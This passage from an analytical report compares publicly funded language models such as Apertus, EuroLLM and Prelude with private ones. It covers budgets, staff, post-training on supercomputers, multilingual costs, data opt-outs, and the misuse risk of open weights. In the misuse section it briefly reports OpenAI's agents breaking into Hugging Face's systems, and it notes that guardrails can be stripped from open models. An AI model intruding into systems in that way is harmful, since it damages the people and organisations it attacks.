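| Swiss AI Initiative | 2025 to 2028 | Cash funding | Probably about 20 million francs |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | Research compute | $141 million |
| Zhipu | July 2024 to June 2025 | Research compute | $216 million |
| OpenAI | 2024 | Research compute | $5 billion |
| OpenAI | 2025 | Research compute | About $8 billion |

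The public figures leave out most computing time, which projects often receive for free. Denain and Wu assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour for chips similar to those in Alps. At that price, the computing time for Apertus's main run was worth $9 million to $18 million, and OpenEuroLLM's grant of 10 million GPU-hours is worth at most $15 million to $30 million. Even with the grant included, OpenEuroLLM's budget for three years is smaller than what MiniMax spent on research compute in one year.

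### Who does the work

Lower pay makes it hard for public projects to hire and keep experienced people. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the pay of junior research scientists at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Doctoral students at Swiss universities probably earn 50,000 to 80,000 francs. At OpenAI's rates, OpenEuroLLM's entire annual budget would pay about 40 junior researchers.

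OpenEuroLLM has to spread that budget over 20 partners, which comes to about €600,000 a year for each. Thomas van Osch leads its computing work from Amsterdam, and OpenEuroLLM's *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* describes his work on machines in Finland, Spain, Italy and Germany. Each machine has its own queue and software, and one has AMD chips, so the staff have to solve some of the same problems several times.

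The Apertus project was more concentrated. Its technical report lists ten institutions, but all 17 members of the core team came from ETH Zurich or EPFL, and they worked closely with CSCS engineers. With another 70 contributors, the team wasn't tiny even compared with DeepSeek, which had roughly 150 researchers and engineers when it made DeepSeek-V3. But many of the Swiss contributors had other research to do, and a university can't easily offer a permanent job to everyone who has learned to train a large model.

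### Why post-training suits these machines badly

Most public supercomputers use batch scheduling, which gives each job a fixed set of chips for a fixed time. This suits pretraining, because every chip does much the same work throughout.

Reinforcement learning is a less regular workload. Some chips generate answers, ordinary processors may check them by running code, and other chips update the model. Answers vary in length, so chips that finish early often have to wait. As the model learns to reason for longer, generating answers takes more of the time and the best split of chips between generating and updating changes, but a batch job usually can't add or release chips while it is running.

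These interruptions waste a lot of computing power. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 15 to 35 percent of their peak speed in pretraining but no more than 20 percent in reinforcement learning. Training a model to use software is harder still, because it needs simulated websites or other services that stay available between jobs. CSCS is now moving a smaller cluster to Kubernetes, a system that cloud companies use to keep such services running.

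But reinforcement learning is still possible under batch scheduling. After careful tuning, the Swiss team managed uninterrupted runs of 18 to 24 hours on Alps. The project's timeline was probably a bigger obstacle. Pretraining of the two Apertus models lasted from March to early August 2025, and the team released the finished assistants in early September. Some preparation could happen earlier, but the team had about a month for the final post-training and tests.

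Skipping reinforcement learning became a much greater disadvantage after OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. By August 2025, OpenAI could make its best model, GPT-5, with less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. Public projects were slow to change. EuroLLM-22B had no reasoning mode, LLM-jp-4 used no reinforcement learning, and OpenEuroLLM released Prelude as a base model.

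There was a much cheaper way to add reasoning. DeepSeek had fine-tuned other companies' models on answers from its reasoning model R1. With this method, a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent on the AIME maths competition, compared with 79.8 for R1 itself. Epoch AI says this kind of training can work with about 4 billion tokens:

6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations

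At Apertus's speed, that would take only about 700 GPU-hours, plus the time to generate the answers. It is also ordinary fine-tuning, which batch-scheduled machines handle well. LLM-jp-4 got much of its reasoning ability from an OpenAI model this way. Apertus would probably have gained less than Qwen did, because it started out weaker at maths, and models trained like this can do worse on tasks outside the benchmarks. Still, neither a shortage of chips nor batch scheduling explains why the first Apertus had no reasoning mode.

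### What more chips would fix

DeepSeek-V3 is the best evidence that public projects could do much better with the compute they already have. The company reported that training the model took 2.8 million GPU-hours, worth about $5.6 million, on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. That is less than half the GPU-hours used for Apertus, yet DeepSeek-V3 was close to the frontier.

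The $5.6 million leaves out earlier research. If DeepSeek's final run took the same share of its research compute as the final runs in Denain and Wu's comparison, the full cost was about $25 million to $58 million. A European government could still afford that. But DeepSeek could use its parent company's GPUs without applying to a committee, and it had a full-time team that stayed together from one model to the next.

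DeepSeek also learned from companies with more compute. OpenAI's o1 had already shown that reasoning training worked. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of its very rough estimate for o1. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of training on Claude's answers. Epoch AI doubts that such methods can fully make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute. So a public project would probably need far more chips to lead the field, but not necessarily to stay within a year of the frontier.

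More chips would shorten queues and allow more trials, which might have prevented Apertus's learning-rate problem, but they wouldn't give a team experience or more time for post-training. Even a generous award doesn't guarantee a large training run, since Sarvam's largest model needed only about 3 percent of the computing power India had promised the company.

Public funders disagree about whether to concentrate their money. In July 2026 the German innovation agency SPRIND chose ten teams to spend two years developing new kinds of AI (*Ten Teams Selected for Next Frontier AI*, 2026). Davies and Vipra warn that general-purpose public computing can spread investment too thinly. The ATOM Project's *Towards fully open models for US research & industry* argues that leading open models require several clusters, each with at least 10,000 H100-class chips, and that dividing the money among many small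 projects won't work. Alps is already that large, but the Apertus team never had more than 4,096 of its chips for a training run.

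## Do multilingual and data-compliance goals explain the gap?

Money, staff and computing time would explain less of the gap if the public teams never meant to reach the frontier. In *Apertus 1.5*, EPFL's announcement of the July 2026 release, project co-leader Imanol Schlag says Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". If that is right, tests of English, maths and coding measure Apertus against a goal its developers didn't have.

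### The case against the usual tests

The *Apertus* technical report names two problems its team wanted to solve: most models serve only a few languages well, and most developers ignore the wishes of people who own the training text. The *EuroLLM-22B* team wanted a model that supports all 24 official EU languages. A team with such goals uses much of its compute on languages that English tests don't measure. It also discards useful text when the owners object, and publishes everything so that others can check it. We should expect its model to score lower than one from a company that cares only about capability.

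The model may also succeed in ways that no benchmark shows. The Swiss canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive documents without sending them to a commercial provider, and a newsroom in Basel uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts. Neither job needs GPT-5. (The canton could run Llama or Qwen on its own computers too, but it couldn't find out what text those models had learned from.)

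Having these goals is a good reason not to call Apertus a failed attempt at GPT-5, but it doesn't establish why the scores are low. The developers did care about scores, since the *Apertus* model card claims performance comparable to that of closed models. If the goals explain the gap, it should shrink in the languages the public teams cared about, and models trained under the data rules should do clearly worse than otherwise identical models that weren't.

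### What extra languages cost

Everything a model learns has to fit into a fixed number of parameters. Adding Finnish uses some of them to store Finnish words and grammar, and each Finnish token takes the place of an English one in training. Researchers call the resulting loss in performance the curse of multilinguality. But training on one language also helps with others, because much of what a model learns about chemistry from English text is useful when it answers in Finnish.

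Before training BLOOM, BigScience ran small trials in which a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on about a dozen languages, did clearly worse on English tasks than a model of the same size trained only on English.

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured these effects in 774 training experiments on models with up to 8 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they trained a model on a single language for 42 billion tokens and recorded how well it predicted text. They then trained a second model on an equal mixture of that language and another, and counted the tokens it needed to predict the first language equally well. The score for each pair is:

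transfer score = (2d − b) ÷ d

Here d is the 42 billion tokens of the single-language model, and b is the number of tokens the two-language model needed. If the second language neither helps nor hurts, the two-language model needs 84 billion tokens, half of them in the first language, and the score is zero. A positive score means the second language helped.

The average score was −0.23 for languages that share a writing system and −0.39 for languages that don't. If those averages are on the formula's own scale, the two-language models needed about 94 and 100 billion tokens respectively, or 12 to 20 percent more than if the languages had not affected each other. Sharing a model hurt performance in English most, since training on English helps other languages more than training on them helps English. The loss from adding languages was smaller in larger models.

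There may be no fundamental reason for the loss. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space in which a model represents meanings needs to grow by only a fixed amount each time the number of languages doubles. Real models still got worse as they covered more languages, by an amount that depended on the data and compute. The loss is also uneven across languages. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) found that enlarging a model until its average quality recovered still left many of the original languages worse off.

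Another disadvantage of supporting many languages comes from the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. A larger vocabulary means Finnish or Latvian text takes less compute to process, but it also uses more parameters. Prelude has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and the two tables that convert tokens to numbers and back hold about a quarter of its 9 billion parameters. The share is 7 percent in EuroLLM-22B, which has a smaller vocabulary and more parameters overall.

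The tokeniser can't explain why Apertus fell behind Llama, because their vocabularies are about the same size. The Swiss team compared four companies' tokenisers on 55 languages and adapted Mistral's, which varied least between languages in the number of tokens it needed for the same text.

### How much English the models saw

Even on a very pessimistic assumption, Apertus had plenty of training in English. About 60 percent of its 15 trillion tokens were English, maths or code. If the other 40 percent had taught the 70-billion-parameter model nothing useful for English tests, the rest would still have come to:

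6 × 70 billion × 9 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations

That is slightly more than DeepSeek used for all of DeepSeek-V3 and about three times the total for OLMo 2-32B, which beat Apertus on most of the English tests.

Multilingual training is an even weaker explanation for Prelude's gap with the frontier. OpenEuroLLM reports that English, maths and code made up 80 percent of Prelude's training mixture, or about 8 trillion tokens. The other languages in its set of 35 shared the remaining 20 percent.

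The objection is much stronger for BLOOM. Only about 41 percent of its 366 billion training tokens, or 150 billion, were English or code. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, nearly all of them English, so BLOOM had about half as much English and code.

This calculation counts text and ignores the parameters that other languages take up. If those languages had crowded out English, the smaller Apertus should have suffered more than the larger one. These are the base models' scores, in percent, next to those of Meta's models of the same size:

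| Test | Apertus-8B | Llama 3.1-8B | Apertus-70B | Llama 3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (English) | 61.6 | 63.4 | 65.2 | 75.9 |
| Global-MMLU (15 languages) | 55.3 | 52.1 | 58.2 | 69.8 |
| INCLUDE (44 languages) | 54.8 | 48.8 | 57.0 | 64.1 |
| SwitzerlandQA (Swiss knowledge, five languages) | 62.1 | 58.5 | 60.2 | 68.6 |

The 8-billion-parameter model's results fit the view that multilingual and data-compliance goals explain the gap. It scored slightly below Llama in English but above it on the other three tests, so the team traded a little English performance for gains elsewhere. The team had the same goals for the 70-billion-parameter model, but it scored 7 to 12 points below Llama on all four tests, so its low learning rate is a more likely cause of that gap.

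### Do public models lead outside English?

EuroLLM-22B allows a more direct test, because its developers ran several exams both in English and in the EU's official languages. The table shows how many points it scored below Qwen 3-32B and below OLMo 3.1-32B, which was trained mainly for English. A negative number means EuroLLM was ahead.

| Test | Behind Qwen, English | Behind Qwen, EU languages | Behind OLMo, English | Behind OLMo, EU languages |
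|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14.2 | 14.3 | 10.3 | 2.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 23.3 | 24.5 | 15.7 | 12.1 |
| HellaSwag | 17.7 | 17.9 | 6.1 | −13.4 |
| ARC Challenge | 5.4 | 9.0 | 3.8 | −4.3 |
| School maths | 9.7 | 14.2 | 9.0 | 11.0 |

The objection holds up well in the comparison with OLMo. When the questions are in EU languages, EuroLLM's deficit shrinks on four of the five tests, and EuroLLM moves ahead of OLMo on two of them.

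Against Qwen, the deficit doesn't shrink on any test. Qwen's English scores on ARC and school maths are close to 100 percent, which may make those two English gaps look too small, but the other three gaps are almost the same in both settings. Alibaba also trained Qwen 3 on many languages, though only about a tenth as many as Apertus covers, and on far more text. A private model can therefore be better in Estonian or Greek even if its developers never made those languages a priority.

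Translation is the main exception. On the translation benchmark WMT24++, EuroLLM-22B scores 83.9 and Google's Gemma 3-27B scores 84.0. On the newer WMT25, which has longer texts, Gemma scores 83.9, three points ahead of EuroLLM and two ahead of Apertus-70B.

Public models also do well in some languages with little text online. On XCOPA, a common-sense test in languages such as Quechua and Swahili, Apertus-70B scored 69.8 percent, the highest of any base model its developers tested. Qwen2.5-72B, which is much stronger overall, scored 68.2. The Apertus team also wrote or collected almost 47,000 training examples in Romansh, which has about 60,000 speakers. No company has much commercial reason to do that, and the data gave Apertus its lead over Llama in translating Romansh.

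Japan's LLM-jp-4 is another partial exception, since one version was level with Qwen3-8B in Japanese but not in English.

None of these comparisons includes a closed frontier model such as GPT-5. The private models they include are open-weight and were behind the frontier, so public models are probably further behind the best private ones in most European languages than the tables show.

EuroLLM's developers didn't have to accept low scores on other tasks to serve many languages. Better post-training raised the 22-billion-parameter model's MMLU-Pro score from 43.0 to 50.8 percent in English and from 39.3 to 46.8 percent in EU languages, while its translation scores stayed the same.

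### Opt-outs and personal data

Website owners can publish a file called robots.txt that specifies which pages crawlers may copy. Developers who respect these files usually follow the version in force when the crawler visited. The Apertus team instead checked the files of the largest English and non-English sites in January 2025 and deleted the text of any site that blocked AI crawlers by then, even from crawls going back to 2013. This removed about 8 percent of the English tokens and 4 percent of the non-English tokens.

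The team also replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with neutral markers. In nine languages, it deleted the 5 percent of documents that a classifier rated most toxic. Enough text remained for 15 trillion training tokens, so the filters didn't shorten the training run, though they could have lowered the quality or variety of the text.

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the opt-outs in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* They trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, one using a standard collection of educational web pages and the other using the same collection without the sites that had opted out. The first model averaged 42.5 percent on ten common tests, and the second averaged 42.8 percent. A third model, whose training data also excluded 1,158 news publishers, averaged 42.6 percent.

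The second model leads only because it scored 5 points higher on WinoGrande, a test of common sense. Without that test, the unrestricted model would lead by 0.3 points. Either way, the difference is too small to matter. One reason the models score so similarly is that much of the blocked text also appears on other sites. Copied passages from *The New York Times* appeared in 0.35 percent of the documents before filtering and 0.27 percent afterwards.

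The result was different for medicine in a second experiment. Fan and colleagues took a model trained on 1.6 trillion permitted tokens and continued training it on another 100 billion, with or without the blocked medical sites. Including them raised its score on a biomedical research test from 61.4 to 63.0 percent. Adding blocked news, maths and science sites made no consistent difference.

There are good reasons not to rely on this study alone. Its supervisors also lead Apertus, so they had an interest in finding that compliance does little harm to performance. The first two models scored only 32 percent on MMLU, where random guessing scores 25, so they may have been too small to benefit from better sources. The Apertus report also refers to allegations that companies trained open-weight models on illegal material, but the study covers only websites, so it can't measure how much a company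 might gain from a large library of copyrighted books.

### Limiting memorisation

The Apertus team also tried to stop the model from reciting its training text. Ordinary training scores the model on every token, so it may memorise a passage that appears often. The goldfish loss, a modified training objective, leaves out about one token in 50:

loss = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | earlier tokens)

P is the probability that the model gave to the correct token xᵢ. Gᵢ is 0 if that token is hidden from the score and 1 if it isn't, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. Whether a token is hidden depends on the 50 tokens before it, so the same tokens are hidden in every copy of a passage. The model gets no direct training on those tokens, however often it sees the passage, so it has to guess them when reproducing the text and usually departs from the original.

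A passage of n tokens has about a 0.98ⁿ chance of containing no hidden token, which is 36 percent for 50 tokens and 2 percent for 200. The team found that the method prevented word-for-word recall even of passages the model had seen 128 times.

The goldfish loss seems to have held the model back only slightly. About 0.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens didn't count towards training. The team's 3-billion-parameter trial model also used the goldfish loss, and it still learned faster than a Llama-style model.

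### Using only openly licensed text

A stricter rule would be to train only on text whose owners have given permission or whose copyright has expired. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of such text from 30 kinds of source, including research papers, government documents, old books and software. They trained Comma, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 1 trillion tokens from this collection.

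Comma beat models of the same size and training length, including the first LLaMA, on more than half of the tests. It did well on MMLU and was far ahead at programming, although all the code it trained on was openly licensed. It was weaker on tests of everyday common sense, probably because its training data has few personal blogs or hobby sites.

The main problem with such a strict rule is a shortage of text. Comma's training repeated some sources six times, and a second version, trained on 2 trillion tokens, repeated some up to 16 times. A run as long as Apertus's would have to repeat those sources around 100 times. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better than both versions of Comma on most tests. But the main public projects also use ordinary web text, so this shortage doesn't explain their results.

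The Apertus team applied a licence rule in post-training. They fine-tuned an unfinished 8-billion-parameter model on a public collection of instructions, with and without the examples that had unsuitable licences. The team reported that removing those examples lowered average performance by 5.8 percent, but nearly all of the loss was on two versions of MMLU. On the stricter version, the score dropped from 51 to 25 percent, no better than guessing, which suggests the model was answering in the wrong format. Scores for school maths and programming rose slightly. The finished 8-billion-parameter assistant scored 61 percent on MMLU, so the loss wasn't permanent.

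### Learning from other companies' models

Public teams could also be at a disadvantage if they refused to train on answers from private models. Kandpal and colleagues avoided all such text because it is unclear whether anyone can freely license the output of a model that learned from unlicensed data.

The larger public projects were less strict about using other developers' models. Apertus's preference training used answers from five Llama and Qwen models, and a Qwen model judged its responses on controversial topics. Its instruction data included about 299,000 examples from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, so some of the answers probably came from OpenAI models. EuroLLM's developers used Qwen models to generate maths problems and solutions for pretraining, and LLM-jp-4 learned to reason from an OpenAI model.

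Data rules don't explain why Apertus and EuroLLM had no reasoning mode. Companies with closed models generally forbid rivals to train on their models' answers, and a public institution can't easily ignore that. But in January 2025, eight months before Apertus came out, DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 under a licence that allows such training. EuroLLM's developers already had reasoning examples and deleted them.

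### Dividing the gap

Apertus is the best case for roughly estimating how much of the gap these goals explain, because it had both goals and Meta trained a model of the same size with the same compute. On MMLU, the 8-billion-parameter base model was 1.8 points behind Llama and the larger one was 10.7 points behind. If the goals lowered both models' scores by about the same amount, they account for about a sixth of the larger gap. The share could be higher, because the Swiss team's more efficient training recipe may have offset some of the loss, but a third seems a reasonable upper limit.

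If Apertus was level with GPT-3.5, it would have scored about 118 on the ECI, 32 points below GPT-5. DeepSeek-V3 scored at least 129 with about half of Apertus's compute, so at least 11 of the 32 points didn't require more compute. The multilingual and data-compliance goals could account for up to a third of those 11, or about 4 points.

Reasoning training accounts for much of the rest. OpenAI's o1 scored 14 points higher than GPT-4o, although the two models had about the same pretraining loss. That leaves about 7 points for GPT-5's extra compute and everything else.

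| Cause | Points of the 32 | What the estimate rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Languages and lawful data | 0 to 4 | Judgement, based on the comparison with Llama |
| Other differences at similar compute, such as the learning rate, the training text and ordinary post-training | 7 to 11 | A measured score for DeepSeek-V3, but an assumed one for Apertus |
| Reasoning training | About 14 | The measured difference between GPT-4o and o1, which might not carry over to Apertus |
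| More compute and everything else | About 7 | What remains after the other three |

These figures could easily be off by several points, because GPT-3.5's score is very uncertain and the causes overlap. For example, reasoning training takes compute, and more compute would have let the Swiss team test other learning rates. But the effect of the goals would have to be about three times the upper estimate to explain even 12 of the 32 points, and neither the opt-out study nor the smaller Apertus suggests an effect that large.

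The goals probably explain a larger share of BLOOM's gap, because so little of its training data was English. But they can't explain all of it, since Meta's OPT, which was trained mostly on English, was also far behind OpenAI's best model.

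## Has a publicly trained model ever been the best one anyone could download?

How much a new open-weight model adds to the risk of misuse depends on what people could already download, not on how close it comes to the frontier. The best private models run on their developers' servers, where a company can refuse dangerous requests and cut users off. But once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can run it in private, and the developer can't recall it. If a stronger model was already available to download, the new one offers a misuser little.

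No publicly trained model has clearly been the best one available. BLOOM came closest, and the later ones were far behind.

### The best open models at four dates

The scores below are from the data behind a May 2026 Epoch AI study, except Kimi K3's, which is from the September version of the index. BLOOM has no score, so its row uses Stanford's accuracy ranking of 28 models.

| Public or state-funded model | Strongest open-weight model at the time | Gap |
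|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, July 2022 | Meta's OPT-175B, for approved researchers; OPT-66B, for anyone | Tenth place, against fourth and ninth |
| Falcon-180B (111.1), September 2023 | Stability AI's Stable Beluga 2 (116.4) | 5 points |
| Apertus-70B, September 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, July 2025 reasoning version (145.8) | About 28 points, if Apertus was level with GPT-3.5 |
| Prelude 9B, December 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3 (157.3) or a newer model | Perhaps 40 points |

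BLOOM has the best claim because Meta gave OPT-175B only to researchers who applied for it. Anyone could download OPT-66B, but it ranked only one place above BLOOM, too small a difference to mean much. BLOOM was probably the best model the public could get in many of its 46 languages, though none of the open models of 2022 could do much.

Falcon-180B, which was trained on rented hardware, scored below Stable Beluga 2, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2-70B. Llama 2-70B without that fine-tuning scored 113.1, and its uncertainty interval overlaps almost completely with Falcon-180B's, so Falcon-180B could have been the best open base model at the time.

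Among the models in Epoch AI's data with unrestricted licences, the smaller Falcon-40B was the best until Llama 2 came out in July 2023, under a licence that allowed most commercial use. In May 2023, Falcon-40B scored below Meta's LLaMA-65B (103.5 to 109.3), but LLaMA's licence ruled out commercial use. That restriction mattered to businesses, but it wouldn't have stopped someone who wanted to misuse LLaMA, because its parameters had leaked onto the internet that March.

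Apertus was far behind the best open models, even though Alibaba trained Qwen3-235B with less compute than Apertus used, about 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations. In Epoch AI's data, the first open-weight models to score above 118, roughly GPT-3.5's level, are Mixtral 8x22B and Llama 3-70B, both from April 2024. Two models from late 2023 came within a point of 118. That would put Apertus about 17 to 22 months behind the best open models and 30 to 42 months behind the best closed ones.

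The figure for Prelude is a rough guess, based on the assumption that Prelude is about as good as Llama 3.1-8B, which scores 115.5. Prelude beat that model in OpenEuroLLM's German tests. Prelude is also a base model and much smaller than Kimi K3. But its size can't explain the whole gap, because models that fit on consumer GPUs have matched the frontier within a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

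### How far behind are the best open models?

In its May study, Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model with the best closed ones on every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. The open models were four months behind on average, or eight points on the ECI. In an earlier study covering January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI found a gap of three months, or about seven points.

The four-month figure depends on a lenient definition of catching up. Epoch AI counted an open model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of resampled versions of the index. When the open model's central score had to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag grew to six months.

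Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6, on 20 April 2026. The closed frontier had passed that score on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. Under the stricter rule, Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind when it came out, and more than six months behind by the end of the study because no better open model had replaced it. Under the lenient rule, it could count as level with Gemini 3 Pro because their scores are so close.

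None of the leading open models in the data came from a public project. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the best at the start of the year, Kimi K2.5 overtook it in late January, and Kimi K2.6 led at the end. Companies also trained the earlier leaders, which SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, lists in order as Llama 2-70B, Mixtral 8x7B, Llama 3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3.

Other estimates of the lag range from about three to ten months. At the low end, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, on which Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months.

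At the high end, *How far behind are open models?* (2026) examined 17 benchmarks and put the lag at four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The analysis measures the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open model doing so. This could exaggerate the lag, because the first model to reach a score has often had some luck, and testers usually run more closed models, giving them more chances at a lucky score.

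Still, other evidence suggests that public tests make open models look better than they are. Interconnects suggests that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the American ones, and reports that open models are very far behind on a few unusual tests. One is WeirdML, a set of unfamiliar machine-learning problems. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that, after 11 months, no open model had matched the WeirdML results of OpenAI's first reasoning models.

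If the private benchmarks are right, the gap between Apertus and Qwen3 is smaller than the table shows. But at the frontier's recent pace, four extra months of lag amount to only about five points, so most of the 28-point gap would remain.

A model's cyber capability matters more for misuse than its general score. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capability, and that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the best open model. That summer, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had reported a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2. The model performed about as well on short, narrow tasks as a Claude model released four months before it, and matched one released seven months before it on longer simulated attacks. AISI's internal tests of earlier open models had shown a gap of six to ten months.

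CAISI, a US government body, also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model in cybersecurity when it came out, though still "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed US models.

### Why public training runs may have added little risk

The argument about misuse can be put as a simple formula:

added capability = the larger of zero and (ability of the new model − ability of the best model already available)

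Someone planning a cyberattack in September 2025 would have had no reason to choose Apertus over the stronger Qwen3, so on this view releasing Apertus added no danger. The same is true of Prelude.

"Ability" has to mean ability at the misuser's task, since a model that is weak in general can still be the best at something specific. "Available" also has to mean that the misuser can run the model. Kimi K3 needs far more hardware than most people own, while Prelude fits on a single good GPU. But Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B, which is about the same size as Prelude, was already available and did at least as well in the published comparisons.

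The current dispute over open models is therefore mostly about what companies release. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports two opposing arguments, neither of which depends on BLOOM or Apertus. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the same kind of system can stop many more attacks. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware group can change its methods in a week, which a hospital can't do.

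### Does publishing the recipe matter more than publishing the model?

The formula measures only what the finished model can do. Public projects also publish how they trained their models, and someone with enough computers could use that knowledge to build a better one.

For Prelude, for example, OpenEuroLLM released the code, settings and logs, along with the data for the main phase of training. It is still preparing the data for the final phase. The team saved a copy of the model every 2,400 steps, or about 20 billion tokens, and has published a series of these copies. As GeekRadar points out, a laboratory can pick one and look up what was happening in the run at that point. In the model card, OpenEuroLLM gives the peak learning rate and explains that it lowered the rate over the last fifth of training. The Swiss team apparently got the learning rate wrong on Apertus-70B, so a tested value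 could save another developer an expensive mistake.

However, a recipe is of little use without the hardware, and repeating Prelude's run would take 1,024 A100s for about two months. A government or a start-up could manage that, but a small group of criminals would find it much easier to fine-tune a stronger existing model. Much of the knowledge wasn't new either. Prelude's design closely follows Alibaba's Qwen 3, and the Allen Institute had already published data, code and training logs for its OLMo models.

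People may have spread more know-how than documents did. Mistral hired three of BLOOM's engineers and later released Mixtral 8x7B, one of the models that set the open frontier. BLOOM may therefore have advanced open models more through its staff than through its own abilities.

### Does it matter that Prelude had no safety training?

OpenEuroLLM warns that Prelude "has not been instruction-tuned, aligned, or safety-filtered" and has no tendency to refuse requests. This seems to make it more dangerous than a company's assistant trained to refuse.

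The difference is smaller than it looks, because users can remove the guardrails from any open-weight model (Semafor, *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds*, 2026). Companies also publish base models. Meta released one for Llama 3.1-405B in July 2024, and DeepSeek followed that December with one for DeepSeek-V3, which used about six times Prelude's training compute. Someone seeking to misuse a model without safety training therefore had much stronger options almost two years before Prelude.

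Safety training still protects ordinary users, who might otherwise get harmful or false answers without looking for them. That is a good reason not to turn Prelude into a public chatbot in its present form, but it has little to do with how much Prelude would help someone determined to misuse it.

### Why AlphaFold 2 is a different case

The reassuring record of public language models doesn't apply to specialised scientific models. A useful protein model, for example, can take so little compute that a university could plausibly train the best one in the world.

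AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence, won the field's main contest in late 2020. DeepMind trained it for about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips. If each core had run at its top speed of about 6.2 × 10¹³ operations a second, the total would have been:

128 × 6.2 × 10¹³ × 11 × 86,400 ≈ 7.5 × 10²¹ operations

The real total was lower, since no training run reaches the hardware's top speed. Even this upper limit is only about a fiftieth of the computation used to train BLOOM, or what BLOOM's 384 GPUs did in two to three days.

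Academics caught up quickly. In mid-2021, about seven months after the contest, a group at the University of Washington published RoseTTAFold, which drew on DeepMind's public descriptions of its method and came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. In 2022, a team led from Columbia University released OpenFold, which was trained from scratch and about as accurate as AlphaFold 2. Several donors provided the computing time, including the public Texas Advanced Computing Center and the companies Nvidia and Stability AI.

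OpenFold added little by the formula above, because DeepMind had already released AlphaFold 2 in July 2021. But DeepMind hadn't released the training code, and OpenFold's training code let other researchers retrain the system for new purposes. Nearly all of those uses are beneficial, and predicting a protein's shape isn't dangerous in itself.

Some biological models could help with harmful work as well as medicine, and a public centre could train one the size of AlphaFold 2 with a small allocation of computing time. Such a model could be the best of its kind that anyone can download, even if the same centre's language models are years behind. Reviewers would have to compare it with other models in its field, and a rule based on training compute alone would probably fail to cover it.
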